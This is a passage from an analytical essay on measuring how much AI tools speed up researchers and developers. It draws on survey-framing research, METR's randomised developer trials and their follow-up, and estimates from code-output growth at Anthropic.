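Companies' actual spending is harder evidence, because the money is real. A company that freely spends the equivalent of 30% of a researcher's salary on her AI use must expect to gain at least that much. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent usage, at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than those prices. A doubling of spending also doesn't mean that the benefit has doubled, since a sensible company keeps spending until the last dollar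 brings in only about a dollar. Spending can therefore set a minimum for what a company believes AI is worth, but its growth rate is a poor guide to how fast uplift is growing.

The trade can be in time instead of money. A manager could say how much later a project's deadline would have to be for her to agree to have her team do it without AI. If she would accept eight weeks instead of four, her answer implies an uplift of 2x for that project, and nobody has to estimate salaries or the value of the work. This is close to METR's question about months, but managers actually face this decision, and a company could hold her to her answer.

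An interviewer could ask a research director how much more computing power they would accept in exchange for giving up AI. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a company whose researchers have an uplift of 2x would need 2.3 times as much computing power to make up for losing AI. At 4x, the figure Anthropic's staff gave for Mythos Preview, it would need 5.4 times as much. If a director would accept three times as much, either the uplift is below 4x or the rule of thumb is wrong for that company.

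## What survey and time-estimation research says about such questions

Asking a manager to answer in weeks instead of dollars avoids the biases of money questions, but time questions have other biases. Psychologists and software researchers have studied these for decades, usually by randomly assigning people different versions of the same question. Most of these experiments didn't involve AI, so they can't show how wrong a particular uplift figure is, but they are good evidence about which wordings change people's answers, and sometimes about the direction of the change.

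### Answer scales and anchors

In *Response scales* (1985), Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues ran two experiments, one with 132 adults and one with 79 employees, that asked people how much television they watched each day. Some people answered on a scale that ran from "up to ½ hour" to "more than 2½ hours". Others answered on a scale that started at "up to 2½ hours". About 16% of people given the first scale reported watching more than 2½ hours, compared with about 38% of people given the second.

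Respondents seem to treat the answer options as information about what is normal. Schwarz and colleagues (1991) describe choosing an option as placing oneself in a distribution. People who think they watch slightly more television than average will pick an option slightly above the middle, regardless of how many hours it lists.

The effect has replicated well. Menon and colleagues (1997) and Winter (2002) found it in reports of consumer spending. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the television experiment and several anchoring experiments in 36 samples totaling more than 6,000 people, and found both effects again.

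Response scales probably affect answers about uplift more than answers about television, because few people keep any record of how much AI helps them. Suppose one survey offers 1x, 1.25x, 1.5x, 2x and "more than 2x", and another offers 1x, 2x, 5x, 10x and "more than 10x". A researcher who believes she benefits about as much as her colleagues might choose the middle option each time, which is 1.5x in the first survey and 5x in the second. A scale that ends at "more than 2x" probably lowers answers, and one that ends at "more than 10x" probably raises them. A company that extends its scale whenever its models improve could therefore record rising uplift even if actual uplift stayed the same.

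A single number in the question can have a similar effect, called anchoring. People start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little, or the number brings to mind cases that fit it. Magne Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad tested this outside the laboratory by paying 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five software projects (summarised in Aranda's 2011 review of their paper). Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik note in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation* that irrelevant and misleading information changed the companies' estimates, though by less than in most laboratory experiments. They also report that estimates for identical work differed depending on whether the client called it a "minor extension" or "new functionality".

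An explanation that makes a survey question clearer can also anchor the answers. When METR asked its staff about their speed with Claude Code, it explained what an answer of 2x would mean, so everyone who answered was shown that number. A survey designer could check whether this matters by using 1.5x as the example for half the respondents and 5x for the other half.

A recent OpenAI survey question gave respondents a starting number. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98% of the academic scientists surveyed expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes (2026), the 250 respondents had to imagine an important discovery that would take 10 years without AI. The shared baseline makes their answers easier to compare, but if people adjust too little from 10 years, their estimates will be too long and the implied speedup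 will be too low. Answers in round numbers of years also convert into widely spaced speedups, since eight years implies 1.25x, five years 2x and two years 5x.

The order of questions can also affect estimates. In *Sequence effects in the estimation of software development effort*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik asked 362 software professionals to estimate three large tasks of similar size in random order. Estimates rose by an average of 10% from the first task to the second. If a survey always asks for the time with AI before the time without it, an effect of this size would raise every uplift figure by 10%.

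### "How long?" and "how much?"

Before Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik ran their experiments on request formats, they searched for earlier research comparing "How long will this take?" with "How much can you do in this time?" and found none. A consistent person's answers to the two questions should imply the same speed of work.

Researchers gave 54 employees of a web-development company the same description of a small software system. One group estimated the total hours needed to build it. The other group estimated how many of its features the company could deliver in the first week with 30 hours of work, and then how many hours the remaining features would take. The median total was 220 hours in the first group and 85 in the second. Forty-six outsourcing companies had been paid to estimate almost the same project, and their median was 190 hours, so 85 hours was almost certainly too optimistic.

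A second experiment with other software professionals gave medians of 200 and 120 hours. The difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant, so the replication is weak support at best.

The second group's optimism about the first week seems to have carried over to the rest of the project. They assumed about 10 hours per feature in the first week and 13 hours afterwards, while the group that estimated the total assumed about 28. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik then tested the effect of the period's length by asking students how long a friend would need to copy 24 pages of a book by hand. The median estimate was 270 minutes among students who first said how many pages she could copy in half an hour, and 420 minutes among those who first considered two hours. In another experiment on reading a textbook chapter, the effect disappeared when the period was about as long as the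 whole task.

These results may help explain why two questions meant to be equivalent produced different answers in METR's survey. Respondents estimated a length of time for the months question and an amount of work for the fraction question. If people are more optimistic when estimating how much they can do in a fixed time, they will think they could manage quite well without AI, which lowers their implied uplift. Consistent with this, the fraction question got the lowest answers.

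The sizes of the differences are also plausible. Changing the format altered the software estimates by a factor of 2.6 in one experiment and 1.7 in the other, while METR's value medians differ by at most a factor of 1.4. METR's typical respondent thought a month was about half the time needed, so a smaller gap would be expected if the effect shrinks as the period approaches the length of the whole task. This is still only a partial explanation, because the software professionals were planning new work, while METR's respondents were imagining an alternative version of work they had already done.

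Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik advise managers to avoid the "how much" format. For uplift, the same advice would favour the months question over the fraction question, although people usually underestimate work time in the "how long" format too.

### Years, tasks and occupations

Question framing has also affected answers in surveys about the future of AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for the research project AI Impacts. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents estimated the probability that this would happen by given years, and the other half estimated the years by which it would reach given probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, while the second group's put it 17 years away.

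The project's surveys in 2016 and 2022 found a difference in the same direction. The combined forecast for all respondents fell from 37 years to 24 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The choice of wording changed the forecast by more than this 13-year drop. The trend was still visible, since even the later of the two 2023 forecasts was earlier than the combined forecast from 2022. Uplift surveys could also show real growth even if their estimates of the level are badly wrong, as long as the wording stays the same.

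The gap was even larger between two descriptions of what sounds like the same event. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do all occupations only by 2116. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey, gives a median of 100 years until a 50% chance that machines could do all occupations.

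Grace and colleagues are careful about calling this a framing effect. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents predicted when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first probably leads people to give a later date. Some respondents may also believe that a job involves more than a list of tasks.

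Wording and question order can both affect answers in an uplift survey. "How much faster does AI make your tasks?" and "How much faster does AI make you at your job?" sound similar, but the second may bring to mind meetings, waiting and decisions, which people don't usually think of as tasks. Any difference in the answers would come partly from a real difference in speedup and partly from what the wording suggests. A survey that first asks people to name the work AI helps with least will probably get lower estimates than one that first asks about the work it helps with most.

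These forecasts are now mainly useful as experiments on wording. AI Impacts has since published results from a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers. Its reanalysis of the 2023 data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, handles the gap between answers to differently worded questions by reporting a range. The experts think machines will most likely become able to do all human work between 2048 and 2103.

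*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a newer survey from April and May 2026. Its definition of artificial general intelligence refers to both occupations and tasks. AI must outperform strong professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected most of the panel to agree by 2050 that such a system existed, assuming they would agree before 2100. The post gives results for only one version of the question, so they can't show whether the old framing effects have faded.

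Some questions are less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that four versions of a question about human extinction or similarly bad outcomes got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. Those figures are close enough to support the claim that researchers take the risk seriously. But a factor of two would matter a great deal in estimates of uplift, where it is the difference between 2x and 4x.

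### Planning and memory

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own future work will take. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik cite a review that found software projects take an average of 30–40% more effort than estimated. They also cite evidence that software professionals are overconfident in their estimates. Ranges they were 90% sure would contain the true effort did so only 60–70% of the time.

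People tend to underestimate how long projects will take. If they make the same error when estimating how long a task would have taken without AI, they will underestimate their uplift. Suppose a developer knows from her records that a task took five hours with AI, and she estimates that it would have taken ten hours by hand, for an uplift of 2x. If the work would really have taken 35% longer than she thinks, or 13.5 hours, the correct uplift is 2.7x.

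The error may be smaller if a researcher estimates the time both with and without AI before starting. She will probably be too optimistic about both, but if both estimates are too low by the same proportion, their ratio is still correct. Practice at answering the uplift question won't necessarily make people better at it, because they never find out how long the work would have taken without AI, whereas in ordinary planning they eventually find out how long the project took.

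Psychologists disagree about why people are too optimistic about how long tasks will take, and the answer affects how a survey should word its questions. One explanation is that people imagine the steps of a task going smoothly and ignore how long similar tasks took before. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik cite experiments by Buehler and Griffin in which people became more optimistic when they focused more on the future, and suggest asking how much effort similar tasks took in the past. The equivalent question for uplift would be "How long did tasks like this take you before you used AI?"

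Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) proposed a different explanation, that people do use their memories but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. In that case, asking about the past would only repeat the error. Written records from before the person used AI, such as timesheets, would be a better remedy. Records will also matter more as time passes, because a researcher who has used coding agents for three years has only old memories of doing the same work by hand.

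Memory errors can change estimated uplift in either direction, depending on whether they affect the remembered time with AI or the estimated time without it. Suppose a task took five hours with AI and would have taken ten by hand, so the true uplift is 2x.

| What the respondent remembers or imagines | By hand | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both times, each 20% too short | 8 hours | 4 hours | 2x |
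| The time by hand 20% too short, with the AI time recorded | 8 hours | 5 hours | 1.6x |
| The AI time 20% too short, with the time by hand correct | 10 hours | 4 hours | 2.5x |

The second row shows a risk for survey designers. Recording the AI half of the comparison makes that half more accurate but also removes an error that was cancelling another one. The third row could plausibly describe people who forget the time they spent waiting for an agent or checking its output, though none of these experiments tested this.

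Listing the parts of a task tends to increase estimates. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in which people judged a patient's chance of dying from natural causes to be lower than the sum of their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. Kruger and Evans (2004) also found that people gave longer time estimates for tasks such as holiday shopping after listing what the tasks involved.

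A survey that asks "How long would it have taken you to find the data, write the script, fix the bugs and draw the plots without AI?" will therefore probably get a higher answer than one that asks about "the analysis". Listing the steps only for the work without AI will raise the uplift figure. That may make the answer more accurate, since people tend to underestimate such times, but nobody knows whether the increase is the same size as the underestimate. Dividing a task by time instead of by its parts can have the opposite effect. The web company's staff gave much lower totals when they considered the first week separately from the rest.

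Correcting uplift answers for the planning fallacy alone would be a mistake. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed they had a speedup of about 1.25x. Multiplying by 1.35 to correct for optimism about unaided work would give 1.7x, but the timed result was 0.84x. The planning fallacy would have lowered the developers' estimate, so something with a larger effect must have raised it.

### Time saved and speed

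People can still misjudge time savings even when they know exactly how fast they work. If a task takes 60 minutes by hand, going from 1x to 2x speed cuts the time from 60 minutes to 30, saving 30 minutes. Going from 3x to 12x cuts it from 20 minutes to 5, saving only 15. The second improvement saves half as much time but looks much larger, whether one compares the differences in speed (nine against one) or the ratios (four against two).

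People overestimate the time saved by making something fast even faster, and underestimate the time saved by speeding up something slow. The Swedish psychologist Ola Svenson has studied this mistake, called the time-saving bias, since 1970. In one experiment, which Jarrett (2008) describes in *We're useless at choosing between time-saving options*, people compared two plans for reorganising a clinic. The first would raise the number of patients each doctor saw per day from five to 11, and the second from four to eight. Most people thought the first plan would free more doctors, but with 100 patients a day it would free about 11, and the second would free 12.5.

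Svenson, Gonzalez and Eriksson (2014), in *Modeling and debiasing resource saving judgments*, measured how far people misjudge the labour that a speed increase saves. They told 29 psychology students about two production lines that each had to make 1,000 units. The first line had sped up from, say, 40 to 60 units per person-month. The students had to say how fast the second line, already making 80, would need to go to save the same amount of labour. They could not use pens or calculators. The correct answer is 240, and the average answer was 107.

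The table converts four of their ten problems into uplift factors, with 40 units per person-month as 1x.

| Improvement to match | Starting speed of the other line | Correct new speed | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x to 1.25x | 2x | 3.3x | 2.4x |
| 1x to 1.5x | 2x | 6x | 2.7x |
| 1x to 1.75x | 2x | 14x | 3.0x |
| 2x to 3x | 1x | 1.2x | 1.7x |

Twelve of the students said they had matched the ratios between the speeds and ten said they had matched the differences. Both rules give wrong answers, because time saved depends on the difference between one divided by the old speed and one divided by the new speed. The same formula applies to cars' fuel use, with miles per gallon in place of speed, and Larrick and Soll (2008) found the same bias there. Over 100 miles, replacing a car that does 10 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves five gallons, while going from 25 to 50 saves only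 two.

People can easily make this mistake when asked about successive AI models. Suppose a researcher's first coding assistant raised her speed from 1x to 2x, and she feels that a new model has helped "as much again". She will report 3x if she thinks in differences and 4x if she thinks in ratios. If she means that it saved as many minutes again, no speed is high enough, because the first assistant already saved half the time and the new one would have to save the other half.

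The direction of the error depends on what the respondent knows and what the survey asks for. If she has a good sense of her speed and the survey asks how many hours the newest model saves, she will probably give too high a figure. If she has a good sense of the hours and the survey asks for a speed, she will probably give too low a figure, as the students did when the other line was already fast. Two surveys of the same staff could therefore disagree because one asked for percentages of time and the other for multiples, even if every respondent had an accurate sense of the work.

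Multiples suit questions about how much more people could produce, and minutes suit questions about a fixed amount of work. If the researcher has a fixed daily task that normally takes one hour of her eight-hour day, going from a 3x to a 12x speedup on it saves another 15 minutes, and her uplift on that day's tasks rises only from 1.09x to 1.13x. If she can instead fill her day with such tasks, and they are all equally useful, she produces four times as much at 12x as at 3x.

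Experience reduces the bias but does not remove it. *The time-saving bias* cites a field study in which Peer and Solomon (2012) asked drivers about the journeys they were making at the time. Taxi drivers overestimated the time they could save by driving faster, but by less than other drivers did.

Training has had mixed results. Svenson gave people the correct answers to practice problems in daily sessions for a week, and they learned extremely slowly. In the 2014 experiments, asking students to judge the first line's savings before matching them made only a slight difference. Having them judge two successive speed increases on a single line, where they could notice that the second saved less, helped more, but some bias remained.

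A survey can spare respondents the conversion by asking how many minutes a specific task takes by hand, with last year's model, and with the current model. The analyst can then calculate the speedups. If someone answers 60, 20 and 5, the speedups over working by hand are 3x and 12x, and the current model saves 15 minutes compared with last year's.

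## Timing the work instead of asking

A respondent who gives an estimate in minutes still has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. A randomised trial replaces that guess with recorded times. METR ran one between February and June 2025 and also asked participants how much they thought AI had helped. The trial remains the clearest test of whether people can tell how much AI speeds them up.

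### How the 2025 trial worked

METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. According to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, their projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and ran it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

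The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. They reported the hours they spent on each, including time spent on changes reviewers requested. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not influence which tasks they chose or how they divided them. Studies that count pull requests or lines of code don't have this protection, since AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done.

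Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average in the raw data, but by chance they were also slightly harder. METR adjusted for this by comparing tasks that developers had expected to take equally long without AI, which reduced the difference to 19%.

### What people expected

METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result. These forecasters knew the trial's design, the projects involved and how many of the developers had used AI tools before.

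| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% less | 1.25x |
| 34 economists | 39% less | 1.64x |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Recorded result | 19% more | 0.84x |
| Confidence interval for the result | 2% to 39% more | 0.98x to 0.72x |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. Forecast and recorded times had a correlation of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But the developers were wrong even about the direction of AI's effect, and their view of it barely changed after they did the work.

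One likely reason is that they did each task only once, either with AI or without it. To notice a 19% slowdown, they would have had to compare about eight tasks done with AI to about eight done without it, and the tasks varied in length from minutes to hours.

The slowdown is also surprising because the developers could have stopped using AI whenever it didn't help. If they had known it was slowing them down, and had cared only about speed, they would have put it aside and finished in about the normal time. Some may have preferred to work more slowly with less effort. Newman (2025) points out in *Not So Fast* that correcting code is often easier than writing it, and that people can relax while they wait for the AI. These benefits would not appear in the recorded times, but they don't explain why developers thought they had been faster.

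Outside experts predicted less accurately than the developers, even though METR paid them for accuracy. The incentive was weak, because under the payment formula an expert who predicted 1.64x would still have earned about $18 of a possible $50. Asking experts to predict other people's uplift is therefore not an obvious way to correct errors in self-reports.

### Where the time went

METR's staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and analysed the 74 recordings that passed their quality checks. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle somewhat more often. Newman suggests that waiting may have broken their concentration.

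Much of the AI's code was not good enough for these projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to the code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the result and did the work by hand. If developers forgot some of the time they spent checking and fixing this code, that could explain part of their overestimate.

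### Objections to the trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample, and the confidence interval barely excludes zero effect. The overestimate is much more certain than the slowdown. Even if AI added only 2% to the time, developers who thought it had made them 1.25 times as fast would have overestimated their speed by a factor of nearly 1.3.

The tools are now long out of date. Newman notes that agents such as Claude Code were so new that none of the developers had adopted them. The 0.84x result is therefore not evidence about anyone's uplift in late 2026.

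Lack of practice could have contributed too, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Some developers also told METR that being in an experiment had led them to use AI too much. Newman reports that those who used it as they normally would still slowed down, but by less.

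The developers' familiarity with the code probably mattered more. AI slowed them down more on tasks where they rated themselves as experts, and several said that it lacked the undocumented knowledge they had built up. AI was more useful on unfamiliar work. One developer, using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time, estimated that AI had saved three hours.

This objection matters for AI research uplift. Newman argues that some work at AI companies, such as coding a small training experiment, suits AI better than maintaining a large, old project does. Staff there could have been faster with AI in early 2025 even though these developers were slower. But that wouldn't mean they could judge their own speedup any better.

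Developers might also have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code for tasks of the same forecast length, but line counts vary so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others, whereas this explanation predicts that they would slow down more.

Other problems seem minor. Developers could have worked unusually hard on tasks without AI to beat the machine, but Newman notes that this effect should have faded as the novelty wore off, and it did not. Only 13 tasks remained unfinished, split about evenly between the two conditions. The hours were self-reported, but the lengths of the screen recordings gave similar results.

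### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and a wider range of projects. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from ten developers who had been in the first trial and 47 new ones. But *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the results did not reliably show how much AI was helping.

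| Group | Change in time with AI | Speed factor | Confidence interval for the speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | 18% less | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x |
| New developers | 4% less | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x |

The main problem was that people who expected AI to help them a lot avoided working without it. More developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI (METR, 2026). METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but the pay cut makes it hard to know how much attitudes had changed.

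Participants could still choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% said they held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Holding back a few such tasks can hide most of the uplift. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two each take two hours with AI and 20 without it. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speedup of 2.8x. If the developer submits only the first eight, the experiment will show no speedup.

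METR notes that selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing tasks in the example are also a minority, only a fifth of the total. How much they matter depends on whether the developer would ever have spent 20 hours on them by hand. If not, they are new tasks, and 2.8x overstates the gain in value.

After learning that they couldn't use AI, some developers also failed to finish tasks they had submitted. One completed none of the tasks assigned to be done by hand. If people mostly abandon the tasks that are slowest by hand, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is.

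Even the hours became hard to count, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a developer supervises two agents on two tasks from nine to eleven. If she records two hours for each task, the experiment counts four hours of work instead of two. If she records only the minutes she spent attending to each agent, she may leave out the time spent switching between them.

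METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. That is reasonable, since most of the known problems would make AI look less helpful. But METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The change from 0.84x to 1.22x is not a growth rate, because it compares 16 developers with the 10 of them who were willing to come back.

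### Differences between tasks and developers

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses METR's published data to examine whether AI saved more time on some tasks and for some developers. Across the whole sample, AI reduced task time by 6%, a speed factor of 1.06x. The reduction was 12% (1.14x) on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. For the developer with the largest estimated gain, AI reduced task time by 25% (1.33x).

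So the developers had some idea of where AI would help, but they probably expected too much. A 12% reduction saves an hour only if a task takes more than eight hours without AI. This comparison is rough because TFD did not calculate the uncertainty and chose the one-hour cut-off partly for the larger difference it produced.

TFD also tried to estimate how much selection might have lowered the measured speedup. The calculation assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, and that they resemble those with the largest gains in the data. Averaging the missing and observed halves gives a reduction in time of about 20%, or a 1.25x speedup.

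TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large speedup, but the result is not an upper limit, because the missing tasks may be unlike any in the data. Cutting a task from 20 hours to two, for example, is a 90% reduction, far larger than the largest gain TFD found for any developer. The analysis shows that modest selection can't turn these results into a twofold speedup, but developers who didn't take part could still have had one.

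### One task and two models

METR's pilot in November 2026 avoided these problems by giving everyone AI and the same task. Participants had little reason to refuse, and they couldn't hold back the tasks that suited AI best. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

METR measured how long each group took to reach the same result, rather than how much better one group's final result was, so the answer is a speed factor. If one group makes a script run three times as fast and the other makes it run four times as fast, those figures alone don't show how much time the better model saved.

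But the speed factor can depend on the time limit. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group made almost all its progress by the fifth hour and then got stuck. With a five-hour limit, the same work would have given a speedup of only about 1.1x (5 divided by 4.4). If the group was still improving steadily at eight hours, the limit matters less. Future trials could report the speedup at several levels of performance to show how stable it is.

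The eight-hour limit also refers to active human work. This avoids some of the confusion over agents running in the background, but it changes what the speedup means. If a new model needs half as much supervision but takes just as long to run, people's active time falls by half, although the result arrives no sooner. This helps a researcher who has other work to do, but not a project that is waiting for the result.

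Although its baseline is an older model instead of unaided work, the pilot can still help track growth. If a later model were 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5 on similar tasks, its speedup over Opus 4.6 would be 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7x. Each comparison adds error, and the result applies only to the kind of task tested. Making a script run faster is well suited to AI because anyone can check the result by running it, but there is no such test for deciding which experiment is worth running.

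The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating how long a fixed set of tasks would take an unaided person, then timing people doing them with the latest AI. This keeps the no-AI baseline without requiring anyone to work without AI. One example task is writing a JavaScript interpreter, which might take 80 hours unaided. The post estimates that testing each new model on 50 tasks would cost about $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in fields such as AI research.

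The proposal depends on people's estimates of how long work would take unaided, which tend to be too low. Comparisons between models would still be sound, because the same wrong estimate applies to each. If the next model cuts the time for the interpreter from four hours to two, it has doubled people's speed on that task, however long the work would take unaided.

### Projects that take months

METR's timed tasks took hours, while a research project can take months or years. A large speedup on parts of a project may not produce more finished research. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and randomly gave 400 of them access to Claude Code. After six months, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers.

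Six months may be too short for the extra projects to become papers. Writing, discussion with co-authors or some other step may now be holding the work up. Or the extra projects may be less promising ones that people would not have started without AI. These explanations imply very different long-run uplift, and only a longer study could distinguish them.

The trial also measured the effect of being offered Claude Code, which is smaller than the effect of using it. People who received it had free access for only two months, and many did not use AI for the main parts of their work. For example, 34% of the people given access used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. When so few people change how they work, even a large gain for those who do will barely raise the group's average.

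Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already chosen to adopt coding agents. They produced more research than researchers who had not, and an AI grader rated their work more highly. But people who adopt new tools early may have been more productive to begin with, so a survey that compared only these two groups could easily have overstated AI's effect. Random assignment therefore matters as much for whole projects as for single tasks.

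Timing works best for short, well-defined tasks that people choose before they know whether they will have AI. The 2025 trial therefore came close to measuring uplift on what METR calls old tasks. It could not capture the value of work that developers would take on only with AI. It also would not have detected a benefit from AI helping someone abandon a bad idea early, because the tasks were fixed before timing began.

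### Correcting later surveys

The developers in the 2025 trial reported 1.25x when the recorded figure was 0.84x, so they were too high by a factor of 1.49. A forecaster could correct later survey answers by dividing them by 1.49, or by adding 39 percentage points to the reported change in time, since the developers reported taking 20% less time and actually took 19% more. Both corrections fit the 2025 result exactly, but they give very different estimates for larger uplifts.

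| Survey answer | Divided by 1.49 | With 39 points added to the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.0x | 0.95x |
| 3x | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| 4x | 2.7x | 1.6x |
| 12x | 8.1x | 2.1x |

The second rule can't be right in general, because it would cap the corrected uplift at about 2.6x, however fast AI became. Dividing by a constant is more sensible, but a single trial can't show that the same constant applies to small and large uplifts. Even for the 2025 developers, the confidence interval is consistent with any factor from about 1.3 to 1.7.

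The questions also differ. The developers estimated how AI had changed the time for tasks they had fixed in advance. The 3x median in METR's 2026 survey covers whatever respondents chose to do with AI, and the 4x from Anthropic's staff refers to output. Dividing either figure by 1.49 corrects at most for misjudged speed, not for the effects of task choice.

The causes of error have probably changed too. In 2025, developers seem to have underestimated the time they spent prompting and checking an unreliable tool. People who now give an agent several days' work are unlikely to be wrong about whether it saves time, but they may have little idea how long the work would take by hand. Some people, perhaps including METR's own staff, may already have lowered their estimates because of the 2025 result, and adjusting those estimates again would correct for the same error twice.

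The 2025 trial is good evidence that skilled people can overestimate their speedup by about half, even after many hours of practice. This gives us reason to suspect that later estimates are also too high, but we can't reliably calculate by how much from this trial alone. To measure the error, researchers need to ask for estimates in trials of current models. In a fixed-task trial, they could let each participant try both models on practice tasks and ask how much faster the newer one makes them. If participants said 2.7x and the timed result was 1.8x, the error would again be a factor of 1.5, and researchers would have a much better case for applying that correction to other surveys.

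## Output and model progress inside AI companies

Until researchers run such trials, forecasters can compare staff estimates with evidence that doesn't depend on people's sense of their own speed. Companies can count merged code, have a model read transcripts of staff's work with AI, or measure how fast new models improve. If staff achieve 4 or 12 times as much as they would without AI, some of the gain should be visible in these measures.

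### Eight times as much code

At Anthropic, the amount of code each contributor merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025 and reached eight times its old level in the second quarter of 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. But the company doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so staff have little reason to inflate the count. Many of them think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though some disagree.

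In July, Kwa argued that an 8x increase in code output implies a researcher uplift above 2x. His simplest estimate, the square root of 8, or 2.83x, assumes that researchers spend half their time on code both before and after AI. That share could fall if other work holds them up once coding is fast, or rise if code can replace other work.

Kwa therefore repeats the calculation for different elasticities of substitution between code and everything else, using the same kind of formula Cunningham applies to time shares.

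| Elasticity | Coding speedup needed for 8x the code | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift barely changes with the elasticity because two effects offset each other. At low elasticities, researchers now spend less time coding, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. That would free nearly all their coding time for other work. At high elasticities, AI has made coding only four or five times as fast, but researchers now spend most of their time on it. Kwa considers elasticities below 0.5 implausible because they would mean that Anthropic's researchers hardly code any more. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how much time its researchers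 spend coding.

The estimate is this stable partly by luck, because it depends least on the elasticity when code output has grown about 7.4-fold, which is close to the 8-fold figure. If output reached 20 times its old level, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4x at an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0x at an elasticity of 2. The method will therefore become less useful if code output keeps growing.

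AI probably also helps more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, where mistakes do more damage. In a second model, Kwa assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so an 8x speedup on low-stakes code implies a 2x speedup on high-stakes code. If low-stakes code took between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, researcher uplift in this model is between 2.33x and 2.66x.

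### Is the new code worth as much?

These models treat a new line of code as equal to an old line of the same kind, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa calculates that developers in METR's 2025 trial added about 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. If the same is true at Anthropic, code output adjusted for the extra lines has risen 4.4-fold, and the second model's uplift estimate falls to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

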